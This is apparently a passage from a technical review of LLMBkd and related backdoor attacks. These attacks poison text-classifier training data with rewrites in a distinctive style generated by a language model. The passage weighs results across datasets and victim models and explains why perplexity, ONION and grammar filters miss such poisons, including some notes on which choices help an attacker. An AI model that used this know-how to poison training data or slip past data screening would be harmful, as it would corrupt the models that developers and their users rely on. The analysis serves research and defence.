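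Some of the comparison runs seem to have failed. In six of the 48 combinations, random choice had a success rate of exactly zero and a clean accuracy of 50% on SST-2 or 86% on the hate-speech data, probably because the victim model gave the same answer to every text. The last column of the table leaves out these six combinations.

| Texts chosen | Average success, all 48 | Average success, other 42 |
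|---|---|---|
| Random | 42% | 48% |
| Minimum | 68% | 68% |
| Above50 | 55% | 58% |
| Below50 | 53% | 56% |

Without the failed runs, the gain from Minimum falls from 25 percentage points to about 20, which is still large. Minimum also beats both borderline strategies, as expected if misleading poisons work best. Below50 may have done worse because it had too few texts, since a classifier misclassifies few of its own training examples.

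The gain depended strongly on the victim model. On the LSTM, the average success rate rose only from 58% to 61%. These tests used BERT as the stand-in, and texts that are hard for BERT may not be hard for an LSTM. This supports the gradient argument, in which the effect depends on how hard the poison is for the victim model.

Kirci and Gursoy also saw a much smaller gain with StyleBkd on SST-2 than You and colleagues did. Its average success across the four victim models rose from 30% to 34%. This may be because Kirci and Gursoy rank the original texts before adding the trigger, whereas You and colleagues rank the finished poisons. A hard text usually stays hard when a word is added, but paraphrasing may make it easy.

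### Plain rewriting as a test of rarity

If rarity matters, a language model's ordinary prose should be a stronger trigger the less it resembles the clean data. The plain-rewriting results from You and colleagues can test this. The rates below are for 1% poison with selection.

| Dataset | Who wrote the clean texts | Plain rewriting | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | people | 40% | 97% |
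| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 50% | 99% |
| HSOL | people | 85% | 100% |
| AG News | people | 96% | 100% |

The ToxiGen result fits the explanation best. ToxiGen's clean texts are in GPT-3's default style, and the generator was a later model from the same family, so the rewrites differed little from the clean texts. For SST-2, You and colleagues point to the matched formatting, which removed one of the main differences between the rewrites and the original reviews.

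With Llama 3 as the generator, You and Lowd found an even weaker effect on SST-2. Plain rewriting succeeded only 11% of the time, not much above the clean classifier's error rate of 7%, even with poison selection and 5% poison (about 346 texts). They give the same reason, that the rewrites overlap with the clean reviews. The result also shows that hard poisons alone are not enough. The attacker had the hardest rewrites available, but they shared no feature that the classifier could easily distinguish from the clean data.

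The 85% on HSOL is harder to interpret, because some of the rewrites may get past even a clean classifier just by hiding the profanity.

Plain rewriting did best on AG News. This is surprising because the dataset's clean texts are edited news items, which one might expect to resemble a language model's prose more closely than tweets do. BGMAttack, which also uses the generator's own wording as its trigger, did well on the same dataset, though with wrong labels and far more poison. Machine prose may differ from human journalism in ways that a classifier can detect even if a reader would not.

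The 96% has other possible explanations. At the same poisoning rate, AG News receives more than 15 times as many poisons as SST-2, and a weak trigger works better with more poisons. StyleBkd, for example, succeeded 39% of the time on AG News with 108 poisons and 80% with 1,080. News items are also longer than the review fragments, which gives the generator's style more room to show.

The headlines may matter even more. You and Lowd removed them from AG News for their later experiments because the clean items had capitalised headlines and the rewrites did not. If the 2023 experiments left them in, a missing headline was a perfect sign of poison, and the classifier could have learned that instead of the prose style. The 96% therefore shows that the classifier could tell rewritten news from the original items, but not that it relied on style to do so.

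To the extent that the writing style matters, developers could create the same shortcut by accident. If they have too few examples of one class, they might have a language model paraphrase the existing ones, which would make machine-written prose a sign of that class. Plain rewriting should become a weaker trigger as more of the clean data comes from language models, as it does in ToxiGen.

### When a poison is hard because its label is wrong

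Poison selection cannot distinguish a subtle positive review from a negative one mislabelled as positive, so it tends to pick any mislabelled texts among the candidates.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in images. The more they altered a photograph, the better the attack worked and the less plausible the label became. They therefore limited the changes so that every image they inspected still matched its label. Poison selection for text has no built-in limit of this kind.

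SynBkd's poor result in the 2025 label check is probably an example. In the same check, readers agreed with only 69% of Addsent's labels, though the sample was small. You and Lowd think wrong labels helped both attacks succeed, which casts doubt on the large gains that selection gave them in the earlier experiments. LLMBkd is less prone to wrong labels because its instruction specifies the sentiment.

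Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole benefit of selection. The Above50 strategy uses only texts that the stand-in classifies correctly, which should exclude most mislabelled texts. It still beat random choice by about ten points, excluding failed runs. Kallima and Gupta and Krishna's attack also altered texts to make them harder to classify, with the aim of keeping their labels correct. With these alterations, both attacks needed less poison or succeeded more often.

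But selection can make the poisons easier to find. In one test, Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 mislabelled poisons. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random 300 would usually include one or none. For a text with the target label, a high loss means a low probability of the target class, so a developer with some trusted data can produce much the same ranking as the attacker and read the texts at the top. If the labels are correct, though, the developer will have to notice the style to recognise the poisons.

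## Do these poisons succeed more often than hand-designed triggers?

LLMBkd clearly beat all four hand-designed triggers on film reviews, with or without poison selection. On the other three datasets, at least one hand-designed trigger did about as well as LLMBkd when every attacker used poison selection. It is also unclear how much of each success rate comes from the poison and how much from rewriting the test texts.

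### The 2023 comparison

Wencong You and colleagues ran all five attacks against RoBERTa with correctly labeled poison and averaged each result over three training runs with different random seeds. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, except on AG News, a much larger dataset than the others, where they used 0.02% to 1%. LLMBkd and StyleBkd both used biblical style, so they differ mainly in the system that rewrites the text.

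The opening table of the 2023 paper, which lists LLMBkd at 92% on film reviews, has no label for the setting. It must cover attacks without selection, because the figures with selection elsewhere in the paper are all higher. The table below gives the rates with selection, at 1% poison.

| Attack | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9% | 7% | 28% | 77% |
| Addsent | 86% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
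| SynBkd | 52% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 45% | 40% | 79% | 80% |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| LLMBkd, Gen-Z | 97% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| LLMBkd, sports commentator | 98% | 96% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-3.5's poisons succeed more often than those from StyleBkd's trained model on every dataset, by 20 to 60 percentage points when both use the same style. This is the most convincing result in the table. Much of the gap is probably due to StyleBkd's model imitating the style only weakly.

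The advantage over the other triggers is less general. Addsent matches LLMBkd on HSOL and AG News, and SynBkd matches it on ToxiGen and AG News. On SST-2, LLMBkd with plain rewriting reached only 40%, while Addsent reached 86% with the same amount of poison. This contradicts the claim by You et al. that LLMBkd with 1% poison does as well as the older attacks with 5% for all styles and datasets.

Trigger length can hardly be the only reason Addsent succeeded on AG News. You et al. attribute that success to a longer trigger phrase, "in recent events, it is discovered", but it is only one word longer than the phrase they used for film reviews, and Addsent reached 99% on HSOL with a four-word phrase.

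SynBkd reaches 100% on AG News for a simpler reason. Its paraphraser handles long texts badly and drops capital letters, and one of its news items begins "when friday friday was mr. greenspan". A classifier can easily learn to recognise such text, but so can anyone who reads the training data, and it is doubtful whether a garbled item still fits the label "world". An attacker who needs readable, correctly labelled poison could use little of this text.

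The four baselines may also be too easy to beat, because they were designed for attacks that use wrong labels. The comparison leaves out Kallima, which was designed for correct labels, and BITE, a clean-label attack that gradually adds words already associated with the target class. In many of Kirci and Gursoy's tests, however, the older triggers beat BITE once the attacker chose hard texts to put them in, so the baselines with selection are probably reasonable competition.

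### Other victims, styles and generators

You et al. repeated the comparison with BERT and with XLNet, another pretrained model of similar size. Each table cell gives LLMBkd's success rate in biblical style, then the best rate for a hand-designed trigger. All attacks used selection. The poisoning rate was 1%, except on AG News, where it was 0.1%, or 108 poisons.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
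|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96%, 93% (Addsent) | 97%, 86% (Addsent) | 99%, 87% (Addsent) |
| HSOL | 100%, 81% (Addsent) | 100%, 99% (Addsent) | 100%, 60% (SynBkd) |
| ToxiGen | 99.5%, 98% (Addsent) | 99.0%, 99.2% (SynBkd) | 99.6%, 98% (Addsent) |
| AG News | 99.7%, 99.2% (Addsent) | 98.7%, 99.5% (Addsent) | 97%, 99% (Addsent) |

LLMBkd comes first in nine of the twelve cases and is within two percentage points of the best attack in the other three. Its success rate never falls below 96%. The success of hand-designed triggers varies much more with the victim model. Addsent succeeded 99% of the time on HSOL against RoBERTa but only 23% of the time against XLNet, and BadNets reached 83% on ToxiGen against BERT but 28% against RoBERTa. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model therefore has good reason to prefer LLMBkd's biblical style, even on datasets where another trigger can match it.

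Only bold styles are this reliable. Without selection, LLMBkd's tweet style succeeded just 26% of the time on SST-2, about the same as SynBkd, while StyleBkd's tweets succeeded 12% of the time. Short, informal film reviews are already somewhat like tweets, so the low rate fits the idea that a trigger has to be rare in the clean data. An attacker who picks an inconspicuous style and cannot use selection may therefore lose most of LLMBkd's advantage.

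The choice of generator made less difference. You et al. tested 12 styles on SST-2 with both gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 and got similar results, although gpt-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model, was often more effective.

Clean accuracy was almost unchanged on three datasets. On SST-2, it was 94% to 95% with 1% poison and 93% without. It fell on ToxiGen, an exception that You and colleagues don't mention when they report nearly no decrease. Accuracy there was 86.3% without poison and between 83.4% and 84.9% with it, across all attacks. A two-point drop is only about 18 of the 896 test texts, and the clean model may have scored high by chance. But all 16 poisoned results were lower, so the poison may have slightly reduced accuracy.

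### Later tests

The 2023 results come from the group that invented the attack, and the generators they used are now several generations old. A different group, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), compared LLMBkd with their own attack, EST-Bad, in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*. They used BERT as the victim and ChatGPT as the generator. The rates below are for SST-2 with correct labels and 3% poison, or about 208 texts.

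| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain rewriting by ChatGPT | 27.1% |
| StyleBkd | 37.2% |
| One rare word | 77.1% |
| LLMBkd | 91.4% |
| Optimised word, inserted at random | 93.5% |
| EST-Bad (optimised word, worked in by ChatGPT) | 94.2% |

LLMBkd again does far better than StyleBkd. The rare-word trigger does much better than BadNets did in 2023, when BadNets had a success rate of 9% with selection. The rare-word attack used three times as much poison, and its trigger was a single word instead of several. The large gap between LLMBkd and BadNets in 2023 therefore depended partly on how You and colleagues set up BadNets.

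A fixed word can also succeed as often as a style if the attacker chooses it well. To find one for film reviews, Li and colleagues use a batch of negative reviews and a classifier trained on clean data. Starting with the word "the", they use the classifier's gradients to estimate which words in its vocabulary would push those reviews furthest towards "positive". They test the best candidates, keep the most effective one and repeat the search with a new batch. One word they found this way was "beautifully". EST-Bad then has ChatGPT rewrite each text to include the word, as in "Beautifully lame, even among the ranks of lame horror flicks." The success rates of the top three attacks are within three points of each other on a test set of 872 reviews, too close to rank them confidently.

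Li and colleagues changed the 2023 attack by telling ChatGPT which style to use but not which sentiment to express, so each poison had to keep the label of its original text. That may be why LLMBkd did slightly worse here than against BERT in 2023, despite using three times as much poison.

In 2025, You and Lowd reran LLMBkd with Llama 3 70B as the generator and RoBERTa still as the victim. They used 5% poison with selection and averaged the results over five seeds.

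| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleBkd, Bible | 67% | 86% | 90% |
| SynBkd | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| Addsent | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The biblical style works as well with Llama 3 as with GPT-3.5, but with this much poison, differences between the attacks are hard to see. Almost every attack succeeds on the blog posts, because the unpoisoned classifier gets only 55% of them right and its answers are easy to change. Wrong labels probably also helped SynBkd and Addsent on SST-2.

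For the tweet style, You and Lowd report a success rate of 96% in most of their tables and 88% in another, compared with 26% for the 2023 version. The newer attack used a different generator, Llama 3, but it also used five times as much poison and benefited from selection, so the improvement cannot be credited to the generator alone. For bold styles, GPT-3.5 already had a success rate close to 100%, so a better generator could hardly raise it.

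The versions of BERT and RoBERTa used here have 110 and 125 million parameters. *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models* (Schram, 2024) tested a much larger victim, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but with a fixed grammatical trigger instead of a style. The trigger was the future perfect continuous, as in "will have been waiting", which is extremely rare in ordinary text. Against DistilBERT, a small classifier, it succeeded 95.8% of the time with 0.5% poison and 100% with 1%. Against Llama 2, the backdoor was meant to make the model translate into Italian after it had been fine-tuned not to, and the best success rate was 76.8%. The tasks are too different for the gap to show that larger models are harder to backdoor. But the DistilBERT result is another reason to think hand-designed triggers can do better than the four usual baselines.

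### Would the test texts fool a clean classifier?

To see how many of the victim model's errors on triggered texts come from the poison, one can give the same texts to a classifier trained without it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed reporting the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\right|$$

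Here $T_p$ is the set of triggered test texts, $f_p$ is the classifier trained on poisoned data, and $f_c$ is the one trained on clean data. The researchers applied this to earlier attacks that used wrong labels. BERT is the victim model in the table.

| Attack and dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| SynBkd, SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
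| StyleBkd (Bible), SST-2 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| StyleBkd (Bible), hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |

An inserted token hardly affects a clean model, but most of StyleBkd's successes in this experiment would have happened without any poison. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Some rewrites are so unlike the training data that the classifier misjudges them. Others change the text's meaning, so the classifier is right to assign the target label.

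The difference can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. If the clean model already misclassifies 80% of the texts, poison can add at most 20 points. StyleBkd's 14.7-point increase on SST-2 is about three-quarters of the maximum possible, assuming the poisoned model still misclassifies every text the clean model did. On the hate-speech data, by the same calculation, the increase is only about a tenth of the maximum.

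We can't assume the 80% figure applies to the 2023 comparison, where StyleBkd with biblical style succeeded only 19% of the time on SST-2, even with poison in the training data. If a clean model had misclassified 80% of those test texts, training on a few dozen extra positive reviews in the same style would not have lowered the rate. The two experiments must have used quite different rewrites or victim models, so the figure for LLMBkd has to come from its own test texts.

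None of the LLMBkd comparisons above includes that figure in its tables, but the published results still limit what it could be. Poison should make the classifier more likely to choose the target class, so if a poisoned model puts only a small share of the test texts in that class, a clean model would probably put about the same share or a smaller one there.

By this reasoning, negative film reviews in GPT-3.5's tweet style would fool a clean model no more than about 26% of the time. For Llama 3's plain rewriting, the limit is 11%, the success rate You and Lowd measured with 5% poison. Rewriting a negative review with a language model is therefore not enough to make a classifier label it positive. Biblical language in particular might still have that effect, perhaps because words like "behold" and "wondrous" sound like praise.

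You and Lowd's tests of a defence called CUBE make this unlikely. CUBE groups the training texts by how the model represents them and discards the outliers before the final training. If it catches nearly all the poison, the resulting classifier is close to a clean one. On SST-2, CUBE reduced the success rate of biblical style from 99.6% to 6.0% and that of tweet style from 95.9% to zero. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94%, so the filtering had not simply damaged the classifier. Both reduced success rates are below the clean model's ordinary error rate of 7%, which suggests that Llama 3's negative reviews are easier to recognise than the originals. On AG News, the success rate of biblical style fell from 100% to 11%. For these two datasets, nearly all of the attack's success with Llama 3 seems to come from the poison. This evidence is indirect, and the GPT-3.5 texts from 2023 may behave differently.

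There is no comparable evidence for the two abuse datasets, where a rewrite that softens the abuse may fool even a clean classifier. Li and colleagues found that both attacks that rewrite the whole text with ChatGPT succeeded more than 90% of the time on HSOL, including plain rewriting, which succeeded only 27% of the time on SST-2. They explain that ChatGPT tends to remove offensive language when it rewrites a tweet. Their instruction did not ask it to keep the text abusive. The 2023 instruction did, but nobody checked whether GPT-3.5's rewrites were still abusive.

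LLMBkd's near-perfect scores on HSOL and ToxiGen are therefore weaker evidence than its scores on film reviews. The researchers could add the missing control with little extra work by running the test texts through the classifier trained on clean data, which poison selection already requires.

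## Why do perplexity and grammar checks miss them?

A developer who distrusts the training data can screen it before using it, and the screens that take the least compute check for bad writing. They work well against rare tokens, because "cf" makes no sense wherever the attacker puts it, but badly against LLMBkd. A language model usually writes correct biblical English on request, and the result is often more fluent than the clean data. These screens are therefore more likely to flag ordinary texts than poisons.

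### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text from left to right and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to guess among 20 equally likely tokens.

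If a model gives the four words of "the film was dull" probabilities of 1/10, 1/50, 1/5 and 1/100, their product is 1/250,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 250,000, or about 22. Adding the trigger "cf" makes the sentence "the film cf was dull". If "cf" has a probability of one in a million, and the probability of "was" drops from 1/5 to 1/20 because "cf" is a poor clue to the next word, the product is one in a trillion. The perplexity is then the fifth root of a trillion, or about 251, more than ten times the original.

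The simplest filter computes each training text's perplexity and deletes the texts that score above a cut-off. The developer can set the cut-off using trusted texts, for example at the level that only 5% of them exceed.

Perplexity checks work less well on long texts because one odd token has little effect on the average. If the attacker inserts the same "cf", with its one-in-a-million probability, into a 40-token news item with a perplexity of 40, the perplexity rises only to about 51. Many ordinary news items probably score higher.

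### ONION and grammar checkers

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed testing each word separately. Their defence normally runs on the texts that users submit to a finished classifier, though a developer can also use it to clean training data. It has four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text with GPT-2.
2. Delete the first word, compute the perplexity again, and put the word back. Do the same for every other word. This gives a perplexity $p_i$ for the text without word $i$.
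3. Give each word a suspicion score, $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, which is how far the perplexity falls without it.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, and pass the rest of the text to the classifier.

In the invented example, "cf" scores 251 − 22 = 229. In the news item it scores only about 11, but it may still stand out, because deleting an ordinary word usually makes a sentence less fluent and so gives a negative score. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on held-out clean texts.

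One test review contained the words "will leave frowns on mn more than a few faces", with "mn" as the trigger. ONION deleted "mn" along with "screen", a harmless word from earlier in the sentence. It often made mistakes like this, deleting an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, but accuracy on clean reviews fell by only about one percentage point.

ONION found the rare-word trigger in 690 of 912 film reviews. The attack on BERT had succeeded every time without the defence. With ONION in place, it succeeded on 18% of those 690 reviews and all of the other 222, or 38% overall.

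On film reviews, an inserted sentence was harder to remove than rare words, and the attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 76%. Deleting one word from "I watched this 3D movie" leaves a phrase that is just as out of place, so no single deletion lowers perplexity much. On news, however, the success rate fell by 63 points for the inserted sentence and 48 for rare words. This may be because the rare-word attack put five tokens into each news item, and one that ONION missed could be enough to activate the backdoor.

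A grammar checker counts errors instead of estimating probabilities. You et al. used LanguageTool, which checks a text against a long list of rules on things like spelling, agreement, repeated words, capital letters and spacing. The score is the number of times the text breaks a rule. A token such as "cf" will often count as a spelling mistake.

### Why a style gets through

ONION and grammar checkers both look for a fault at a particular place in the text, but a style affects the whole sentence. Suppose the attacker writes "behold a film most dull", and the model gives the five words probabilities of 1/2,000, 1/10, 1/100, 1/50 and 1/20. The sentence's perplexity is 72, well below the 251 for the sentence with "cf".

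ONION has little to delete here. Without "behold", the perplexity might fall to about 45, which gives the word a score of less than 30. Without "most", the sentence becomes "behold a film dull", which is even less natural, so the perplexity probably rises. A threshold low enough to delete "behold" would also delete many names and other unusual words from clean texts. The attack might still work without "behold", because "a film most dull" is also old-fashioned English. The grammar checker finds no errors in the sentence.

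The way a language model writes also keeps perplexity low. The model repeatedly chooses from tokens it considers likely, and another language model will tend to find the same tokens likely. You et al. ran GPT-3.5 with a common setting that restricts each choice to the most probable tokens, which together account for 90% of the probability. This rules out most of the surprising choices that a perplexity filter is designed to find, and that people writing reviews or tweets are free to make.

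### How fluent are LLMBkd's texts?

You et al. measured how each attack changed the average GPT-2 perplexity of a text and its average number of grammar errors. Each cell gives the change in perplexity, then the change in errors per text. Negative numbers mean the text became more fluent or more correct.

| Attack | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | +488, +0.7 | +1,073, +0.8 | +201, +0.7 | +15, +0.4 |
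| Addsent | −146, +0.1 | −2,179, +0.1 | +60, 0.0 | +24, −0.3 |
| SynBkd | −133, +0.6 | −2,603, +3.0 | +27, +2.7 | +149, +5.8 |
| StyleBkd, Bible | −119, −0.2 | −2,240, −0.7 | −5, −1.3 | −12, −0.9 |
| LLMBkd, plain rewriting | −363, −1.3 | −2,829, −1.1 | −47, −1.8 | −18, −1.8 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | −224, −0.4 | −2,871, −1.0 | −56, −1.6 | −16, −1.9 |
| LLMBkd, sports commentator | −312, −0.4 | −2,888, −0.3 | −55, −1.0 | −3, −1.0 |
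| LLMBkd, Gen-Z | −268, −0.6 | −2,859, +0.4 | −64, −1.1 | +21, +0.8 |

On SST-2, biblical style lowers perplexity by 224 and removes 0.4 grammar errors per text, while BadNets raises perplexity by 488 and adds 0.7 errors. A filter that deletes the least fluent texts would therefore tend to delete clean reviews before biblical ones. With Llama 3 as the generator, You and Lowd similarly found that biblical style lowered perplexity on SST-2 by 271.

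The direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few bizarre texts can dominate an average. Plain rewriting lowered the average on SST-2 by 363, so the original reviews must have averaged more than 363. When Li and colleagues measured SST-2 for BGMAttack, also with GPT-2, the originals averaged only 235. By the same reasoning, the tweets in HSOL must have averaged more than 2,888, probably because some of them contain strings that GPT-2 gives almost no probability.

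Poisoned text also looks fluent more easily in SST-2, because the dataset's clean examples are oddly formatted fragments that have high perplexity under GPT-2 and break several of a grammar checker's rules. Even inserting Addsent's phrase lowers perplexity on this dataset.

Perplexity and grammar checks probably miss poisoned text because the inserted words follow one another predictably. Suppose a three-token fragment has a perplexity of 5,000, and the attacker adds five tokens that average 50. The overall perplexity falls to about 280, even though the text now makes less sense. The effect depends on the sample, however. Li and colleagues found that a similar inserted sentence left the average perplexity on SST-2 almost unchanged, at 242.

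LLMBkd has a much smaller advantage on AG News, which is closer to the well-edited text that a company might collect. Biblical style lowers perplexity by only 16, while Gen-Z style adds grammar errors and raises perplexity by 21, compared with 15 for BadNets. A perplexity filter on news might therefore catch more of the Gen-Z poisons than of the BadNets poisons, which use rare tokens. An attacker who expects such a filter would do better to choose a style with standard spelling.

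A grammar check would still help against some older attacks. SynBkd adds nearly six errors to the average news item, which should make its paraphrases easy to find.

### ONION's results against styles

You et al. also tested ONION itself, using poison selection at a 1% poisoning rate. Each cell shows the attack's success rate without ONION, then with it.

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
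| BadNets | 9.0%, 9.8% | 77.2%, 79.8% |
| Addsent | 86.1%, 76.5% | 100%, 99.9% |
| SynBkd | 51.8%, 44.6% | 99.9%, 99.8% |
| LLMBkd, plain rewriting | 39.7%, 21.8% | 96.1%, 96.7% |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 96.7%, 97.6% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| LLMBkd, sports commentator | 97.5%, 98.0% | 99.4%, 99.3% |

ONION made no real difference to the biblical or sports-commentator styles. The increase from 96.7% to 97.6% is small enough to be chance. Plain rewriting on SST-2 is the only LLMBkd trigger in the table that lost much of its success. It was already a weak trigger, so deleting a few words may have been enough to change many predictions.

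However, ONION also failed to stop BadNets on AG News in this experiment, and the attack's success rate rose slightly. BadNets uses rare tokens, which ONION is meant to remove, and Qi and colleagues had used ONION to cut the success rate of rare-token attacks on news by 48 points. A different threshold or a different way of inserting the tokens could explain the discrepancy. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that styles are harder to find than rare tokens, because ONION missed the rare tokens too.

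A more recent experiment avoids this problem. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called BadStyle, in which LLaMA-3.1 rewrites texts in one of six styles. They applied ONION's scoring to instructions from the Alpaca dataset and to customer-support tickets, using each of two language models to compute perplexity. They set a threshold using clean texts and flagged any text with at least one word above it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of texts flagged across the four combinations of dataset and model.

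| Texts | Flagged by ONION |
|---|---|
| Rare word | 78.5% to 83% |
| Inserted sentence | 8% to 10% |
| Informal style | 1.5% to 11% |
| Poetry | 0% to 6.5% |
| Shakespeare | 0.5% to 6.5% |
| Step-by-step style | 0% to 1% |
| ChatGPT's own wording | 0% to 1% |
| Legal style | 0% to 0.5% |
| Bible | 0% |
| Clean texts | 1.5% to 3% |

Here ONION detects rare words but misses nearly all of the styled texts. It flagged none of the biblical texts, though it flagged some clean ones. It flagged 11% of the informal instructions, the highest rate for any style. This fits the Gen-Z result on news, since slang contains more words to which a language model assigns low probability.

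BadStyle targets models that generate text and assumes the attacker controls training, so its success rates are not evidence about LLMBkd. But ONION's score depends only on the text, so the detection rates are relevant to any attack that uses similar rewrites.

Wei and colleagues also measured perplexity. The step-by-step style, which turns a question into a series of short instructions, averaged 10.75 on Alpaca, compared with 19.12 for the clean texts. The difference probably overstates how natural the rewrites are. LLaMA-3.1 both wrote the rewrites and computed their perplexity, and a model's own writing has low perplexity under that model. The step-by-step rewrites also return to the same subject in each sentence, which makes the later sentences easier to predict.

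*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar result for a trigger based on emotional style. After ONION, the attack still succeeded 98.25% to 100% of the time on AG News, depending on the model. ONION did work against at least some attacks in this experiment too, since a comparison attack called CBA succeeded only 26% to 50% of the time after the same treatment.

### Why similarity scores rank the attacks the other way

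Papers on backdoors often report how similar the poisoned texts are to the originals, and by this measure LLMBkd looks like the worst attack. You et al. used two such scores, USE and MAUVE. USE turns the original and the altered text into vectors that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them, with a score of 1 if they point the same way. MAUVE compares the whole collection of altered texts with the clean collection, and is close to 1 if the two are hard to tell apart.

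| Attack on SST-2 | USE | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Addsent | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SynBkd | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| LLMBkd, four styles | 0.19 to 0.20 | about 0.01 |

BadNets ranks first on similarity because it keeps every original word and adds one meaningless token, which barely moves the vector. LLMBkd replaces most of the words and, on SST-2, may also turn a hostile review into a friendly one. A high score therefore means that the attacker made few changes, but those changes may still be easy to notice. You and Lowd found that similarity scores often differ from human readers' judgments.

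LLMBkd's USE scores in this table are also suspiciously low. On AG News, the generator changes only the style and should keep the subject, yet the scores are between 0.06 and 0.07, about what two unrelated texts would get. You and Lowd later used the same encoder on Llama 3's rewrites and got scores of 0.58 to 0.65 on SST-2, while their scores for Addsent (0.82) and SynBkd (0.69) were close to the earlier ones. Switching to Llama 3 is unlikely to explain such a large change by itself. The 2023 calculation may have compared many of the rewrites with the wrong originals. With the later scores, LLMBkd still ranks below the two older attacks, but by much less.

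A developer could not filter out the poison with USE, because it compares a text with its original and the developer has only the poisoned version.

MAUVE is more useful for understanding the attack because it measures how close a style is to the clean data. On ToxiGen, plain rewriting has the highest MAUVE score of the four LLMBkd styles (0.16) and biblical style the lowest (0.02), which fits plain rewriting's much lower success rate there. On SST-2, however, all four styles score about 0.01 even though plain rewriting succeeded far less often than the others, so MAUVE alone cannot predict a trigger's success.

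### Could a filter look for text that is too fluent?

If the poisons are more fluent than the clean texts, the obvious defence is to remove the texts with the lowest perplexity instead. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant figures, although its poisons carry wrong labels and none of its triggers is a style. For tweets, the trigger is any text about AI. For a set of harmless questions that models often refuse to answer, it is a sensitive subject such as preventing self-harm. For multiple-choice questions, it is the format of the answer options.

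They used GPT-2 to compute perplexity and set a normal high-perplexity filter to flag at most 5% of the clean texts. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen poison has a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean text. This is 50% if perplexity doesn't help tell them apart.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean and poisoned | Poisons caught by the normal filter | Chance that the poison is lower |
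|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 25, 21 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Tweets | 233, 59 | 0% | 90% |
| Harmless questions | 92, 35 | 0% | 92% |

The usual filter, which removes high-perplexity text, is useless here, and Wu and colleagues suggest that removing low-perplexity text instead may help. Low perplexity is quite a good sign of poison in the tweets and the harmless questions. Part of the perplexity gap between poisoned and clean text may come from the poisons' narrow range of subjects, so a varied set of styled reviews might be harder to separate from clean ones.

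Even a good low-perplexity filter would flag many more clean texts than poisons, because poisons are rare. Suppose it catches 70% of the poisons in SST-2 and wrongly flags 10% of the clean reviews. With 69 poisons among 6,920 clean reviews, it flags about 48 poisons and 692 clean reviews. A person could read all 740, but only about one in 15 would be a poison. If the developer deleted all 740, they would lose a tenth of the clean reviews and still have 21 poisons in the data.

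The perplexity gap also varies widely between kinds of data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned responses in chatbot training data had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the worked reasoning used to train a model, the perplexities of poisoned and clean examples overlapped almost completely. A cut-off that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. Neither attack uses a writing style as its trigger.

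An LLMBkd attacker can also choose a style with perplexity close to that of the clean data. The sports-commentator style lowers average perplexity on AG News by only 3, and attacks using it succeeded 99% of the time. The perplexities of its texts could still cluster more tightly around the average than those of real news, but a simple upper or lower cut-off would probably miss most of them.

Detectors of machine-written text could look for more than low perplexity. You and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly formed sentences may reveal that a language model wrote them in some settings, such as a forum where most people write carelessly. But short texts contain little evidence for a detector to use. GPTZero caught only 3% of BGMAttack's rewrites on SST-2, and at that rate it would find about two of the 69 poisons. That test used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and both generators and detectors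 have changed since.

Better detectors of machine-written text would not completely solve the problem, because honest people use language models too. If a tenth of the clean reviews in SST-2 were machine-written, a perfect detector would flag 692 clean reviews along with all 69 poisons. Deleting everything flagged would stop the attack, and losing a tenth of the data might be acceptable. But the loss grows with the share of machine-written text, and in ToxiGen the detector would flag the entire dataset.

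The attacker can also ask for less polished writing. The Gen-Z style added grammar errors on both HSOL and AG News but was still a highly effective trigger. A detector that looks for flawless grammar would find little to flag in this text, though a reader might notice the slang.

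## Can people spot the poison, and can the style be made less obvious?

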